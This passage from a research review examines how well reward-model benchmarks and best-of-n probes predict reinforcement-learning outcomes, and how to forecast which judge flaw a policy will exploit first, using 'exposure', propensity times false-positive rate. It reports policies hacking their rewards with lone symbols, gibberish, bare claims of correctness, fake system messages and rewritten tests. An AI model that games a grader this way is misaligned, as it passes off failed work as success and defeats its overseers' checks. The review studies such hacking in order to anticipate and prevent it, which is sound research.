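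They also found that accuracy was most predictive of best-of-n results when the test compared middling answers with poor ones, and most predictive of PPO results when it compared very good answers with middling ones. A likely reason is that PPO optimizes harder, so the policy soon produces mostly good answers and the reward model has to tell them apart.

Kim and colleagues then tried 16 ways of building a benchmark from fixed answers. One used the same kind of pairs as the mathematics part of RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, with a human solution as the correct answer and an incorrect one from a version of GPT-4 without preference training. Scores on these pairs had almost no relation to γ, with an r² between 0.01 and 0.03. Length is probably one reason. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens, compared with 407 for machine-written ones, and the GPT-4 answers were even longer, so a reward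 model could score well or badly on these pairs because of length rather than correctness.

Three changes helped. Rewriting the human solutions in a machine's style made the correct and incorrect answers more alike. Comparing several answers per problem and taking them from many different models both made the scores more reliable. Restyling one model's answer as concise, detailed or formatted text helped much less. The version that matched γ most closely used three correct and three incorrect answers, drawn at random from a pool of models, and counted a problem as passed only if every correct answer outscored every incorrect one. With the Mistral policy, its r² with γ was 0.88 or 0.94, depending on the gold measure.

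This was not the best predictor of PPO, however. The same answers did better with a more lenient rule, which gives credit for each of the nine correct–incorrect pairs that the reward model orders properly. The scores that Kim and colleagues published for each reward model allow a direct comparison:

| Predictor of accuracy after PPO | r², Mistral policy | r², Llama policy |
|---|---|---|
| γ, with accuracy as gold | 0.75 | 0.82 |
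| Best-of-64 accuracy | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| RewardBench-style pairs | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Three against three, strict rule | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Three against three, credit per pair | 0.83 | 0.82 |

Kim and colleagues relate this to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. They advise checking a benchmark against γ without trying to match γ perfectly. A simpler explanation is that γ comes entirely from best-of-n sampling, which depends on whether the top-scoring answer is good, and the strict rule tests nearly the same thing. PPO learns from all the answers it samples, so credit for partly correct orderings is more relevant to it. Kim and colleagues give a similar reason for the difference between the two rules.

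The differences in the table are small for so few reward models. With ten of them, a 95% confidence interval around an r² of 0.74 runs from about 0.25 to 0.93. The table shows no clear advantage for γ over measures that take less compute. Plain best-of-64 accuracy did nearly as well for the Mistral policy, and a well-built static audit did at least as well for both policies. This is some evidence against the idea that only optimization can reveal how a reward model will perform, at least for moderate training on problems with checkable answers. The benchmark still needs answers known to be right or wrong, and it cannot show at what point quality would begin to fall.

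The result may not carry over to other subjects. When Kim and colleagues applied their benchmark design to code and safety, they compared it only with best-of-16 results and ran no PPO. In a different setting, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) compared ordinary ranking accuracy with variants that account for whether an error is harmful. The variants predicted the gold gains from reinforcement learning better, but their correlation with those gains stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

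### Seventeen PPO runs that broke the ranking

A larger comparison is less favourable to best-of-n. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. In most areas, a reward model must pick the one good answer out of four. The team scored 113 reward models on the benchmark and also used each to pick the best of 16 answers on seven other tests. The correlation between benchmark scores and best-of-16 results was 0.87.

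For PPO, Malik and colleagues trained the same policy that had written the best-of-16 answers, Tulu 3 8B SFT, against 17 of the reward models. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on the nine tests they used to evaluate PPO. The results depended heavily on where the reward model came from:

| Reward models | Number | Best-of-16 score | Score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on a Tulu model, with matching training prompts | 9 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
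| The same, but poor on the benchmark | 3 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Built on a Tulu model, with different training prompts | 2 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were the best of the 17 at picking answers, but training against them achieved little. The one with the highest best-of-16 score ranked 15th in PPO and improved the policy by only 0.4 points. Across all 17, the rank correlation between the best-of-16 and PPO scores is only about 0.14.

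Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model for reinforcement learning should come from the same lineage as the policy. Lineage here includes the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, which is the only difference between Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, both built on Llama 3.1 8B. The gap persisted when the team reran these reward models with a weaker KL penalty. Training prompts mattered too, though less. The reward models in the table's last group shared the policy's lineage but were trained on a different set of prompts, and they did somewhat worse than the nine matching ones.

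The probe used the right policy, so a substitute policy cannot explain the mismatch. But best-of-16 amounts to only 1.8 nats of optimization, and its scores come from a set of seven tests, while the PPO scores come from a different set of nine. The PPO scores also come from the best checkpoint of each run, across several settings, so they leave out any later decline. The comparison therefore tests which reward models can improve the policy, and it would miss one that improves the policy early and ruins it later.

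Even when lineage and prompts match, best-of-16 only partly predicts the PPO results. It correctly ranked two of the three poor reward models last, but among the nine good ones its rank correlation with PPO is zero. Those nine differ by only 1.2 points in PPO score, so a team that picked any of them would have lost little. In this experiment, best-of-n could rule out a very bad reward model of the matching lineage, but a high score was no reason to trust one of a different lineage.

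This is hard to reconcile with the PPO results of Kim and colleagues. Their reward models came from many families, and the best one for training the Mistral policy was a Qwen model. The subject may explain some of the difference, since correctness in mathematics leaves less room for a reward model's stylistic biases.

Their scores may also show a lineage effect. With the Mistral policy, Eurus-RM-7b, which is built on Mistral, rose from seventh of ten by best-of-64 to fourth after PPO. With the Llama policy, it fell from third of nine to seventh. ArmoRM, built on Llama 3, fell from sixth to eighth with the Mistral policy and rose from sixth to fourth with the Llama policy. These shifts rest on accuracy differences of a point or two, so they may be due to chance, but they are in the direction that RewardBench 2 would suggest.

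### Order and spread

The two rankings can also differ because best-of-n sampling uses only the order of a judge's scores, whereas reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart they are.

Suppose a policy writes four answers to a prompt. One judge scores them 0, 1, 2 and 3, and another scores the same answers 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 3. Best-of-n picks the same winner from any group of them under either judge. GRPO, however, turns the scores into these advantages:

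| Answer | Even scores | Advantage | Uneven scores | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1.34 | 0 | −0.66 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.45 | 0.1 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 2 | +0.45 | 0.2 | −0.50 |
| 4 | 3 | +1.34 | 3 | +1.73 |

Training makes the third answer more likely under the judge with even scores and less likely under the other. Many other algorithms do not divide by the standard deviation for each prompt, so the overall spread of scores also matters. With these algorithms, updates are small when a judge gives nearly equal scores to all the answers to a prompt. Dividing all scores by ten while keeping the KL penalty fixed has the same effect on the optimal policy as multiplying the penalty by ten.

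Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, worked out the consequences. They define reward variance as the variance of a judge's scores over the answers that the policy gives to a prompt. In an idealized version of training, with exact gradients and very small steps, they prove that the time needed to raise the average gold score by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

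(average reward variance)^(−1/3).

Cutting the variance to an eighth therefore doubles this lower bound, however accurate the judge is. Even if a judge ranks every possible answer correctly, the policy can learn from it arbitrarily slowly, because the judge may give nearly the same score to all the answers the policy is likely to write. For best-of-n sampling, by contrast, they prove that a judge with a perfect ranking is always optimal.

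They tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter policy and a strong reward model as the gold standard. They trained five proxy reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and other models' answers. They created a sixth reward model artificially by compressing the gold model's scores while keeping their order exactly the same. They put all the scores on a common scale so that reward variance reflected how well each reward model separated answers to the same prompt.

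The artificial judge had a reward variance of 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the five proxies. It raised the gold score significantly more slowly than less accurate judges, even though the proxies correctly ordered only 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers. After one pass over the training prompts, the gain in gold score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers, and 0.94 with an average of the two. The artificial judge accounts for much of the negative correlation, and Razin and colleagues note that accuracy does not always correlate negatively with improvement.

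Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. A reward model may give clearly different scores to one policy's answers and nearly equal scores to another's. Razin and colleagues found that the best of four public reward models changed with the policy they trained, so no single ranking was right for every policy. Low reward variance might also partly explain the lineage effect in RewardBench 2, but the PPO tables there do not report variance.

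A related problem affects generative reward models, which write out a preference between answers. *RRC* (2026) compares them with reward models that output a score directly. With the same training data, the generative models ranked answers significantly better, but most of this advantage disappeared in reinforcement learning, where the probability of the preferred label served as the score. A best-of-n probe that used the generative models' rankings would have made them look much better for training than they were.

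Some newer probes ignore the spread of scores by design. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes a best-of-n diagnostic that relates an answer's true quality to its rank among the proxy scores, so any transformation that preserves the order leaves the result unchanged. This suits the diagnostic's purpose, which is to help decide how many answers to sample. But two reward models that rank answers the same way would get identical results, even if one of them could barely train a policy.

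A team that has already run a best-of-n probe can check the spread with almost no extra computation, because the pool contains the judge's scores for many answers to each prompt. The team only has to put the candidate judges on a common scale and calculate the variance within each prompt. A wide spread predicts that the policy will learn quickly from the judge, including from its mistakes, so it is not a good sign by itself. One of the four public reward models that Razin and colleagues tested had the highest reward variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in proxy score, but it was inaccurate, and the gold score did not rise to match.

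## Naming the first exploited flaw from samples of the starting policy

A best-of-n probe can help a team choose between judges, but neither the probe nor a list of a judge's known flaws is enough to identify which flaw the policy will exploit. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, compared a small judge for mathematics with a version they had fine-tuned to grade answers. Fine-tuning made the judge more accurate on a fixed set of answers. But after about 450 training steps, the policy began to exploit the fine-tuned judge with single symbols and strings of gibberish, and true accuracy later collapsed. The policy never exploited the original judge, even though that judge accepted answers consisting only of symbols on 24% of test problems. Huang and colleagues guessed that their policy was too weak to find the original judge's flaws.

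The exposure score of Lyu and colleagues accounts for both the policy and the judge. A team can measure both of its factors before training, so the score is a probe that requires no optimization steps.

### Two rates and their product

Exposure, as explained earlier, multiplies a pattern's propensity by its false-positive rate. With the 256 answers per training step that Lyu and colleagues used,

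expected rewarded exploits per step = 256 × propensity × false-positive rate.

Suppose that in 2% of its answers the policy claims on its own authority to be correct, and the judge accepts the claim 61% of the time. That gives 3.1 rewarded exploits per step. In another 0.5% of answers, the policy claims that some theorem proves it right, without working anything out. The judge accepts this claim 90% of the time, so a static audit would list it as the worse flaw, but it gives only 1.2 rewarded exploits per step.

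To measure the false-positive rate, the team gave the judge the same bad answer to 471 problems and counted how often the judge accepted it. They tested one exact string per pattern instead of averaging over similar strings, because training reinforces the exact string the policy writes. A string's false-positive rate differed from its family's average by as much as 67 percentage points.

To measure propensity, they sampled 4,000 answers from the starting policy, 16 for each of 250 problems, and counted the patterns with rule-based detectors. The detectors ignore any answer that contains a boxed result or real mathematical work, so an ordinary wrong answer never counts as an exploit. The sample contains about 5% as many answers as one of their training runs. If a pattern never appears in the sample, its propensity is very probably below 0.075%, which puts its exposure below 0.19. No pattern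 in the main runs took hold with an exposure below 1.92, so the sample was large enough to find any pattern that could take hold.

### Planting the patterns at known rates

The team studied 14 pattern families. Thirteen came from Huang and colleagues and included empty symbols, gibberish, bare claims of correctness and fake system messages. The last was a phrase that introduces reasoning, with nothing after it.

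Their policy, a version of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, almost never wrote any of these, with only 19 of 174,760 sampled answers matching a pattern. Even a judge that always accepted all 19 kinds of answer would have given an exposure below 0.03, about 70 times too low for the exploitation seen in the study. To have something to predict, Lyu and colleagues raised the propensities by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with exploit strings.

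They chose the doses so that propensity would not simply follow the false-positive rate. They randomly divided the 14 patterns into three groups and set each pattern's dose, its share of the fine-tuning examples, at 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% depending on its group. Together the exploit strings replaced about a quarter of the examples. They built three starting policies and rotated the doses between the groups, so that every pattern appeared once at each dose. A pattern's propensity therefore changed from one starting policy to the next, while its false-positive rate stayed the same because the judges did not change.

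The problems all had whole-number answers, so a hidden program could serve as the gold measure. The hard pool contained problems that the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and the easy pool contained those it had solved five to seven times. Combining the four core judges with both pools and all three starting policies gave 24 runs. Three held-out judges, used to test whether the results would transfer, added nine runs on the hard pool. Three control runs used a policy without planted patterns. These 36 main runs each lasted 300 GRPO steps, with no KL penalty and with the judge as the only source of reward.

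### How often the top-exposure pattern won

Exploitation began in 12 of the 36 main runs. In each of the 12, the pattern whose onset came first, by the five-point threshold given earlier, was the one with the highest exposure.

| Score measured before training | Winners ranked first, out of 12 | AUROC, 24 core runs |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 | 0.937 |
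| Propensity alone | 2 | 0.847 |
| Static accuracy of the judge | cannot rank patterns | 0.379 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score separates two groups. Here each item is one pattern in one run, and the groups are the items that the policy went on to exploit and those it did not. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen exploited item has a higher score than a randomly chosen unexploited one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 if the score is no better than chance and 1 if the score separates the groups perfectly.

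The false-positive rate does well by this measure partly because many of the comparisons are easy. The 24 core runs contain 336 items, and a quarter of those items belong to a judge that accepted no pattern on more than 0.4% of problems. Any score that accounts for the judge's errors will put them near the bottom. Ranking the patterns within a run is harder, and closer to what a team needs to decide what to repair. Within runs, the pattern with the highest false-positive rate was the right one only half the time. In five of the 12 runs, the winning pattern had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest propensity.

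Static accuracy was the worst predictor. Lyu and colleagues treated low accuracy as a sign of danger, so an AUROC below 0.5 means that exploitation was, if anything, more common where accuracy was higher. The core runs had only nine exploited items, too few to be good evidence that accuracy is harmful. They do show that accuracy predicts exploits poorly when all the judges grade ordinary answers well. Balanced accuracy on the policy's own answers was between 0.93 and 0.99 for the six judges the team measured.

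The study also included the two judges from Huang and colleagues. On the hard pool, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge from all three starting points and the original judge from only one. Propensity cannot explain this difference, because both judges trained the same three starting policies. The fine-tuned judge accepted a lone symbol on 63% of problems and a bare reasoning opener on 61%, compared with 13% and 37% for the original. A static audit of these exact strings would therefore have distinguished the judges. An audit of broader families of strings might have missed the difference, since the two judges accepted 30% and 24% in Huang and colleagues' tests, which averaged over several kinds of empty symbol.

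Twelve correct predictions out of twelve is weaker evidence than twelve independent successes would be, because the runs share three starting policies and therefore three sets of propensities. The results support the claim that both rates matter, but they don't show that a plain product is the best way to combine them. The same flaws would have ranked first if the logarithm of propensity had been given anywhere from about half to 1.7 times the weight of the logarithm of the false-positive rate.

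Exposure also predicted fairly well whether exploitation would begin within 300 steps. On the hard pool, exploitation began in 12 of the 13 runs whose top pattern had an exposure of at least 1.92, and in none of the eight runs below that level. The core runs alone give the same cutoff, which was correct for eight of the nine runs with held-out judges. One of those judges, a much larger 35-billion-parameter model, accepted almost nothing except a lone symbol, which it passed on 85% of problems. For the starting policy in which that symbol had the lowest dose, the team predicted no exploitation, and none occurred.

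### Forecasts written down before training

Lyu and colleagues then ran ten more experiments and recorded the predicted winners before each one.

Four of the runs repeated an earlier run but added a rule that rejected one pattern outright, as a patched judge would. The researchers chose cases in which exposure and the false-positive rate predicted different winners. Exposure predicted the winner correctly in three of the four, propensity alone in two, and the false-positive rate in none. In two of the runs, the rule blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most readily, and the winner stayed the same. In the other two, it blocked the previous winner, but another pattern took over and exploitation began only 10 and 20 steps later than before. Patching one flaw at a time may therefore help very little.

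In the one failed prediction, the expected first exploit was a fake system message. The starting policy produced it often, but the judge accepted it only 30% of the time, compared with 26% for the policy's answers overall. Because the fake message did hardly better than an average answer, GRPO would reinforce it only weakly, and a claim of authority became the first exploit instead.

A policy fine-tuned on so many exploits might be unrealistic, so the other six runs used starting policies with only two planted patterns each, which together made up 3% or 3.8% of the examples. The team paired a pattern that had a higher propensity with one that had a higher false-positive rate. In the table, each pattern's exposure follows its propensity and false-positive rate.

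| Higher-exposure pattern | Other pattern | Predicted onset (90% window) | Actual onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of authority: 2.1% × 0.61, 3.3 | Claim of proof: 0.6% × 0.90, 1.4 | 82 (44–153) | 60 |
| Claim of authority: 2.2% × 0.61, 3.4 | Claim of proof: 0.4% × 0.90, 0.9 | 81 (43–151) | 50 |
| Lone symbol: 2.5% × 0.69, 4.3 | Reasoning opener: 0.7% × 0.86, 1.5 | 62 (33–117) | 40 |
| Lone symbol: 2.6% × 0.69, 4.6 | Reasoning opener: 0.6% × 0.86, 1.2 | 59 (32–111) | 40 |
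| Claim of proof: 1.4% × 0.90, 3.2 | Fake system message: 1.9% × 0.30, 1.4 | 84 (45–158) | 60 |
| Claim of proof: 1.6% × 0.90, 3.7 | Fake system message: 2.0% × 0.30, 1.6 | 74 (40–139) | 50 |

The pattern with higher exposure was exploited first in all six runs. Choosing by false-positive rate alone would have given the wrong pattern in the first four runs, and choosing by propensity alone would have given the wrong one in the last two.

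The team deliberately tested only clear-cut cases. They trained a policy only if resampling its measurements left the prediction unchanged at least 90% of the time, and in every run the predicted pattern had more than twice the exposure of its rival. They dropped another pair of patterns before training because its measurements were too close to give a stable prediction. The six successes therefore show that exposure works as a predictor when one pattern has much more of it than the other, but they don't test close cases, where sampling error alone could reverse the measured order.

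### From exposure to an onset step

If exploitation took hold after a fixed number of rewarded exploits, and the policy earned them at a constant rate, then doubling the exposure would halve the time to onset. The main runs came close to this. Across the 12 winners, the best fit was

log t = 5.64 − 1.03 log x,

where t is the onset step and x is the exposure. This is roughly t = 281/x. An exposure of 2 puts onset near step 138, and an exposure of 4 near step 67.

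The fixed number is only an approximation. Training makes a rewarded pattern more common, so the exploited patterns were rewarded at 1.2 to 2.6 times their initial rate, and they had been rewarded between 234 and 804 times by onset. The logarithm of the onset step scattered around the line with a standard deviation of 0.38, so the 90% window runs from a little over half to a little under twice the predicted step.

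In the ten later runs, all nine onsets for correctly predicted winners fell inside their windows, but the windows are wide. A forecast of "between step 44 and step 153" is useful for deciding when to start watching a run closely, but much less useful for deciding when to stop it. In all six two-pattern runs, onset came early, at 62% to 73% of the predicted step, so a team relying on the centre of the window would have been late. The winning patterns in those runs earned rewards at 2.1 to 3.4 times their initial rate, perhaps because there were fewer competing patterns.

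The constant 281 also comes from one training setup. A different learning rate or number of answers per step would presumably change it. Deng and colleagues argue that the starting policy alone cannot predict onset across training recipes. A team can reuse the method of ranking patterns more safely than this formula.

### Why exploitation happened only on hard prompts

In the study, exploitation occurred only on the hard pool. Twelve pairs of core runs differed only in the pool, and in seven of them the policy exploited the judge on hard problems but not on easy ones. On easy problems, even patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 did not spread. The judges accepted the same share of exploit answers, 14.7%, in both pools.

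The explanation is that GRPO, as noted earlier, gives an accepted answer a larger advantage when the judge accepts few others in its group. For rewards of 0 or 1, Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derives the size of this advantage. If the judge accepts a fraction q of the answers to a prompt, the average reward is q and the standard deviation is √(q(1−q)), so an accepted answer gets

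(1−q)/√(q(1−q)) = √((1−q)/q).

With the sample standard deviation in a group of eight, an accepted answer's advantage becomes √(7(1−q)/(8q)). Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 21% of answers on the hard pool and 64% on the easy pool. An accepted answer therefore had an advantage of about 1.8 on hard problems and 0.7 on easy ones, a ratio of 2.6.

A higher reward per success is only part of the story, because the judge also rejects some exploits, and each rejection pushes the policy away from the pattern. Suppose the judge accepts a pattern with probability f. Each accepted exploit earns (1−q) before the division, and each rejected one earns −q. The average is

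f(1−q) − (1−f)q = f − q,

which GRPO then divides by √(q(1−q)). A pattern gains ground only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's other answers.

| Pattern's false-positive rate | Average advantage, hard (q = 0.21) | Average advantage, easy (q = 0.64) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | +0.22 | −0.71 |
| 0.61 | +0.98 | −0.06 |
| 0.90 | +1.69 | +0.54 |

A claim of authority that fools the judge 61% of the time earns far more reward on average than an honest attempt on a hard problem, but slightly less than one on an easy problem. The policy therefore gains nothing by cheating on problems it would usually solve. Lyu and colleagues multiplied the average advantage of cheating over an honest attempt by propensity to get a second score, which raised the AUROC on the core runs from 0.974 to 0.993. Most of the gain came from giving low scores to high-exposure patterns on the easy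 pool, which were harmless. On the hard pool alone, the two scores had almost equal AUROCs, at 0.988 and 0.984. The second score also missed the winner in the masked run where exposure failed.

Hard prompts would still be unsafe without the division by the standard deviation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identified this division as a source of bias because it weights questions differently by difficulty. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that for large groups the weight is 1/√(q(1−q)), which is smallest when the judge accepts half the answers and grows towards both extremes. At the acceptance rates here, the weight is 2.5 on hard problems and 2.1 on easy ones, a ratio of only about 1.2. The rest of the difference in an accepted exploit's advantage comes from subtracting the group average. Without the division, an accepted exploit would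 still score about 0.79 above that average on a hard problem and 0.36 above it on an easy one.

The cause is not certain, because the two pools differed in the sources of their problems as well as in difficulty. The gap in acceptance rates remained when the team compared problems from a single source, but they did not train on single-source pools.

Other experiments also link difficulty to reward hacking. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) reports that a coding policy began rewriting its tests when it could not earn enough reward by solving the tasks, which fits the arithmetic above. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) gave five models puzzles such as Wordle and the Tower of Hanoi, with built-in ways to cheat, without any reinforcement learning. Most of the models cheated more as the puzzles became harder. Difficulty can therefore make a model more likely to cheat, as well as raise the reward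 for each exploit. A team should sample the starting policy on prompts as hard as those in the full run, or it may underestimate both effects.

### The first exploit may not be the last

Exposure describes the starting policy, and a successful exploit soon changes the policy. In three of the six two-pattern runs, the second pattern reached onset 10, 20 and 130 steps after the first and had replaced it by step 300. The second pattern's exposure before training was only 0.9 to 1.5, lower than that of any pattern that took hold in the main runs.

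The same arithmetic explains why claims of proof later displace claims of authority. At first the judge accepts about a fifth of all answers. It accepts claims of authority at a rate of 0.61 and claims of proof at 0.90, so both have a clear advantage, and claims of authority spread first because they are more common. Once they fill most groups, the average acceptance rate approaches 0.61 and their advantage falls to nearly zero. Claims of proof still have an average advantage of about 0.6, so they begin to displace claims of authority.

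This can happen only if the policy still produces the second pattern. In another run with the same two patterns, claims of proof had disappeared from the policy's answers by then, and claims of authority remained the dominant exploit. Second exploits appeared in six runs in the study, and each time the judge accepted the later pattern more readily than the first. The false-positive rate may therefore be the better predictor of where the policy ends up when a run continues well past the first onset. A team that plans to train for a long time has reason to repair the flaws with the highest false-positive rates too, even when their exposure is modest.

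### How much damage an exploit does

Neither rate measures how far true quality will fall. In this study, every exploit replaced the whole solution, so when one succeeded, the policy had stopped solving problems. Many real flaws are less destructive because an answer can contain the rewarded feature and still be correct.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied such cases by adding artificial errors to a perfect checker for arithmetic. One version accepted any answer containing a certain polite opening word, and another accepted any answer containing the name of a programming language. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy reached 85.6% with the perfect checker, 64.3% with the polite-word version and 0.6% with the programming-language version. The policy could add the polite word to a sound solution, but to mention the programming language, it learned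 to write code and then invent the output.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with conditional advantage, the average advantage of answers that contain the feature, as computed by the perfect checker. They estimated both conditional advantage and the frequency of each feature from 10,240 samples of the starting policy. Common features with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, and common features with a positive one usually led to a plateau. Rare features with a negative conditional advantage tended to fade before the policy could exploit them. A team with a gold measure could calculate conditional advantage from the samples it has already drawn for exposure. It would then have a rough idea of which flaw the policy is likely to exploit first and how harmful that would be.

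The same experiments give independent evidence against relying on a judge's overall error rate. One checker wrongly accepted answers within a certain distance of the correct number, on either side. Another wrongly accepted such answers on only one side. This second checker made fewer errors at the start, but training against it gave worse results.

### Flaws that nobody planted

Lyu and colleagues set the propensities of their patterns within a fairly narrow range, with the highest dose about 13 times the lowest. In an ordinary policy, one exploit may be thousands of times more common than another, in which case propensity would probably matter more to the ranking than it did here. Propensity and the false-positive rate may also be related in practice, for instance if a judge tends to accept formats that the policy already favours. The experiment deliberately removed any such relation, so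 its comparison between exposure and the false-positive rate may not carry over to natural flaws.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested a similar probe on flaws that nobody had planted. The reward came from Python tests, about three per task, which let some wrong programs pass. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the starting policy and calculated what share of the programs that passed these tests failed a much larger set. This share predicted on which tasks the policy would earn rewards for wrong programs during 400 steps of GRPO. The rank correlation across tasks was 0.80, and 0.81 and 0.70 for two other small models.

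The policy did not learn to exploit the tests. Wrong programs made up 14.5% of rewarded answers in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, with no clear trend. Training with the larger set of tests instead raised accuracy on new tasks by only 0.2 percentage points. This is probably because the errors had little in common. In the task that produced the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different. By contrast, a judge can wrongly reward the same lone symbol on thousands of unrelated problems. Exposure is meaningful only for a pattern that the policy can learn on one prompt and reuse on others, so a team that grouped all these errors as "wrong code that passes" would calculate a high exposure and wrongly predict an exploit.

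A team can also calculate exposure only for patterns it has thought of. Lyu and colleagues had a good list largely because Huang and colleagues had already seen a policy discover two of the patterns, empty symbols and gibberish, and had based the others on them. EleutherAI, a research group that has looked for early signs of reward hacking in coding tasks, notes that its own method has the same limitation, because a model can find exploits that nobody is monitoring. Reading a sample of the wrong answers that the judge accepts may reveal some unlisted patterns, but only those common enough to appear in the sample.

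The evidence for exposure comes from one small policy, one algorithm and one kind of problem. When that policy trained without planted patterns against the fine-tuned judge from Huang and colleagues, it produced only five matching answers in 76,800 and did not begin to exploit the judge within 300 steps. In the earlier experiments, a policy with 7 billion parameters, also without planted patterns, began to exploit the same judge at around step 450.

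## Exploits too rare for a small sample to show

Lyu and colleagues sampled 4,000 answers, which was enough to reveal any pattern that could take hold within their 300 training steps. A longer run gives rarer patterns more time to take hold, and a smaller sample may contain no examples of an exploit that the full run will produce dozens of times.

### The odds of seeing a rare pattern

If a policy produces a pattern with probability p in each answer, and the answers are independent, the chance that the pattern appears at least once among n answers is

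1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Probability per answer | n = 64 | n = 1,000 | n = 4,000 | n = 59,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 47% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 6% | 63% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.6% | 10% | 33% | 99.7% |
| 0.001% | 0.06% | 1% | 4% | 45% |

The last column represents a full training run. The 325 runs that Deng and colleagues collected averaged about 59,000 answers each. A pattern that has a 0.1% chance of appearing in each answer will probably not show up in a sample of 64, but a run of that length would produce it about 59 times even if training never reinforced it.

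A sample with no exploits still sets an upper limit on how often they occur. If an exploit had a probability of 3/n per answer, a sample of n answers would miss it only about 5% of the time, so a team that sees none can be about 95% confident that the true probability is below 3/n. With 1,000 answers the limit is 0.3%, which still allows for about 177 exploits in a run of 59,000 answers.

The spread of the sample over prompts matters too. Suppose the policy produces a pattern in 10% of its answers to one prompt in a hundred, and never elsewhere. The average is again 0.1%. A team that samples one answer to each of 1,000 prompts has a 63% chance of seeing the pattern. If it instead samples 100 answers to each of ten prompts, it can see the pattern only if at least one of those prompts is affected, and the chance of that is just under 10%. Best-of-n probes usually draw many answers to each prompt,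 so their samples are poorly suited to finding rare exploits.

### One rewarded word at a time

A model may sample a rare exploit during training without learning it. The most direct test of whether training amplifies rare patterns is in Prime Intellect's blog post *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026). The company, which hosts reinforcement learning runs, had a Llama model with 1 billion parameters write stories about an ancient forest. Each run rewarded stories that contained a different word, which the prompt never mentioned, and lasted 100 steps with 128 stories per step.

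| Rewarded word | Starting frequency | Steps until half the stories contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

Prime Intellect concludes that an exploit is not safe however rare it is, because a low starting frequency only delays it. It reports that when the starting frequency is above about 1%, the exploit appears three to five steps sooner with each doubling, and that the relationship flattens below that.

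The evidence for the flattening is that "copper" and "ocean" took almost equally long, but "Tuesday" does not fit this pattern. Across the whole table, each halving of the frequency adds more steps as the words get rarer: about 3 between "forgotten" and "midnight", 12 between "midnight" and "copper", and more than 55 between "copper" and "Tuesday".

The lowest frequencies are also very uncertain. All six are multiples of 1/640, as they would be if the company had sampled 640 stories. In that case "Tuesday" appeared once, "copper" twice and "ocean" three times. One appearance in 640 gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.004% to 0.9%, so the true order of these three words could easily be different.

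There are at least two plausible shapes for the curve. If each training step multiplies a pattern's frequency by the same factor, every halving of the starting frequency adds the same number of steps. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* leads to a different result. In its simplified policy, the update to a behaviour's logit (the number that sets its probability) is proportional to the behaviour's advantage multiplied by its probability. A rare behaviour therefore grows at a lower percentage rate as well as from a lower base. While its frequency f is small, this gives roughly

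df/dt = c·f²,

where c depends on the advantage and the learning rate. Starting from f₀, the frequency takes off near t = 1/(c·f₀), so halving f₀ doubles the wait. The fit of 281/x that Lyu and colleagues found between exposure and onset has this form. The common words in the table look more like the constant-factor case, and "Tuesday" looks more like the doubling, but a single run per word cannot settle the matter.

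The words differ in how easily they fit into a forest story, as well as in frequency. "Copper" fits easily, for example as a copper key. To include "Tuesday", the policy changed its stories so much that the frequency of nine other tracked words moved by more than five percentage points. These changes may have slowed the policy down.

A keyword reward also makes a rare exploit easier to learn than most judges would. The policy is rewarded every time it uses the word, and it can add the word to any answer while still writing the story. At 128 answers per step, "copper" would at first have been rewarded only about 0.4 times per step. For such low exposure, the formula from Lyu and colleagues predicts onset near step 700, but "copper" had reached half the stories by step 45, so the formula does not carry over to this setup.

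The experiment also didn't test the levels of rarity that most need testing. A word that appears once in 640 answers has a 79% chance of appearing in a sample of 1,000, so an ordinary probe's sample would usually have included even "Tuesday". The claim that no level of rarity is safe extrapolates the trend to patterns hundreds of times rarer than any Prime Intellect tested.

In further runs, the company rewarded the word "silver" alongside a score for following formatting rules. When an answer had to satisfy every rule to earn that score, which the policy almost never managed, "silver" reached half the answers at step 38. It took 58 steps with partial credit for each rule, and 77 with partial credit on only seven of the rules. Adding a rule that banned the letter v, and so ruled out "silver", made the policy adopt the word sooner, probably because the ban made the formatting score harder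 to raise. So the starting rate alone does not determine onset, as Deng and colleagues also found.

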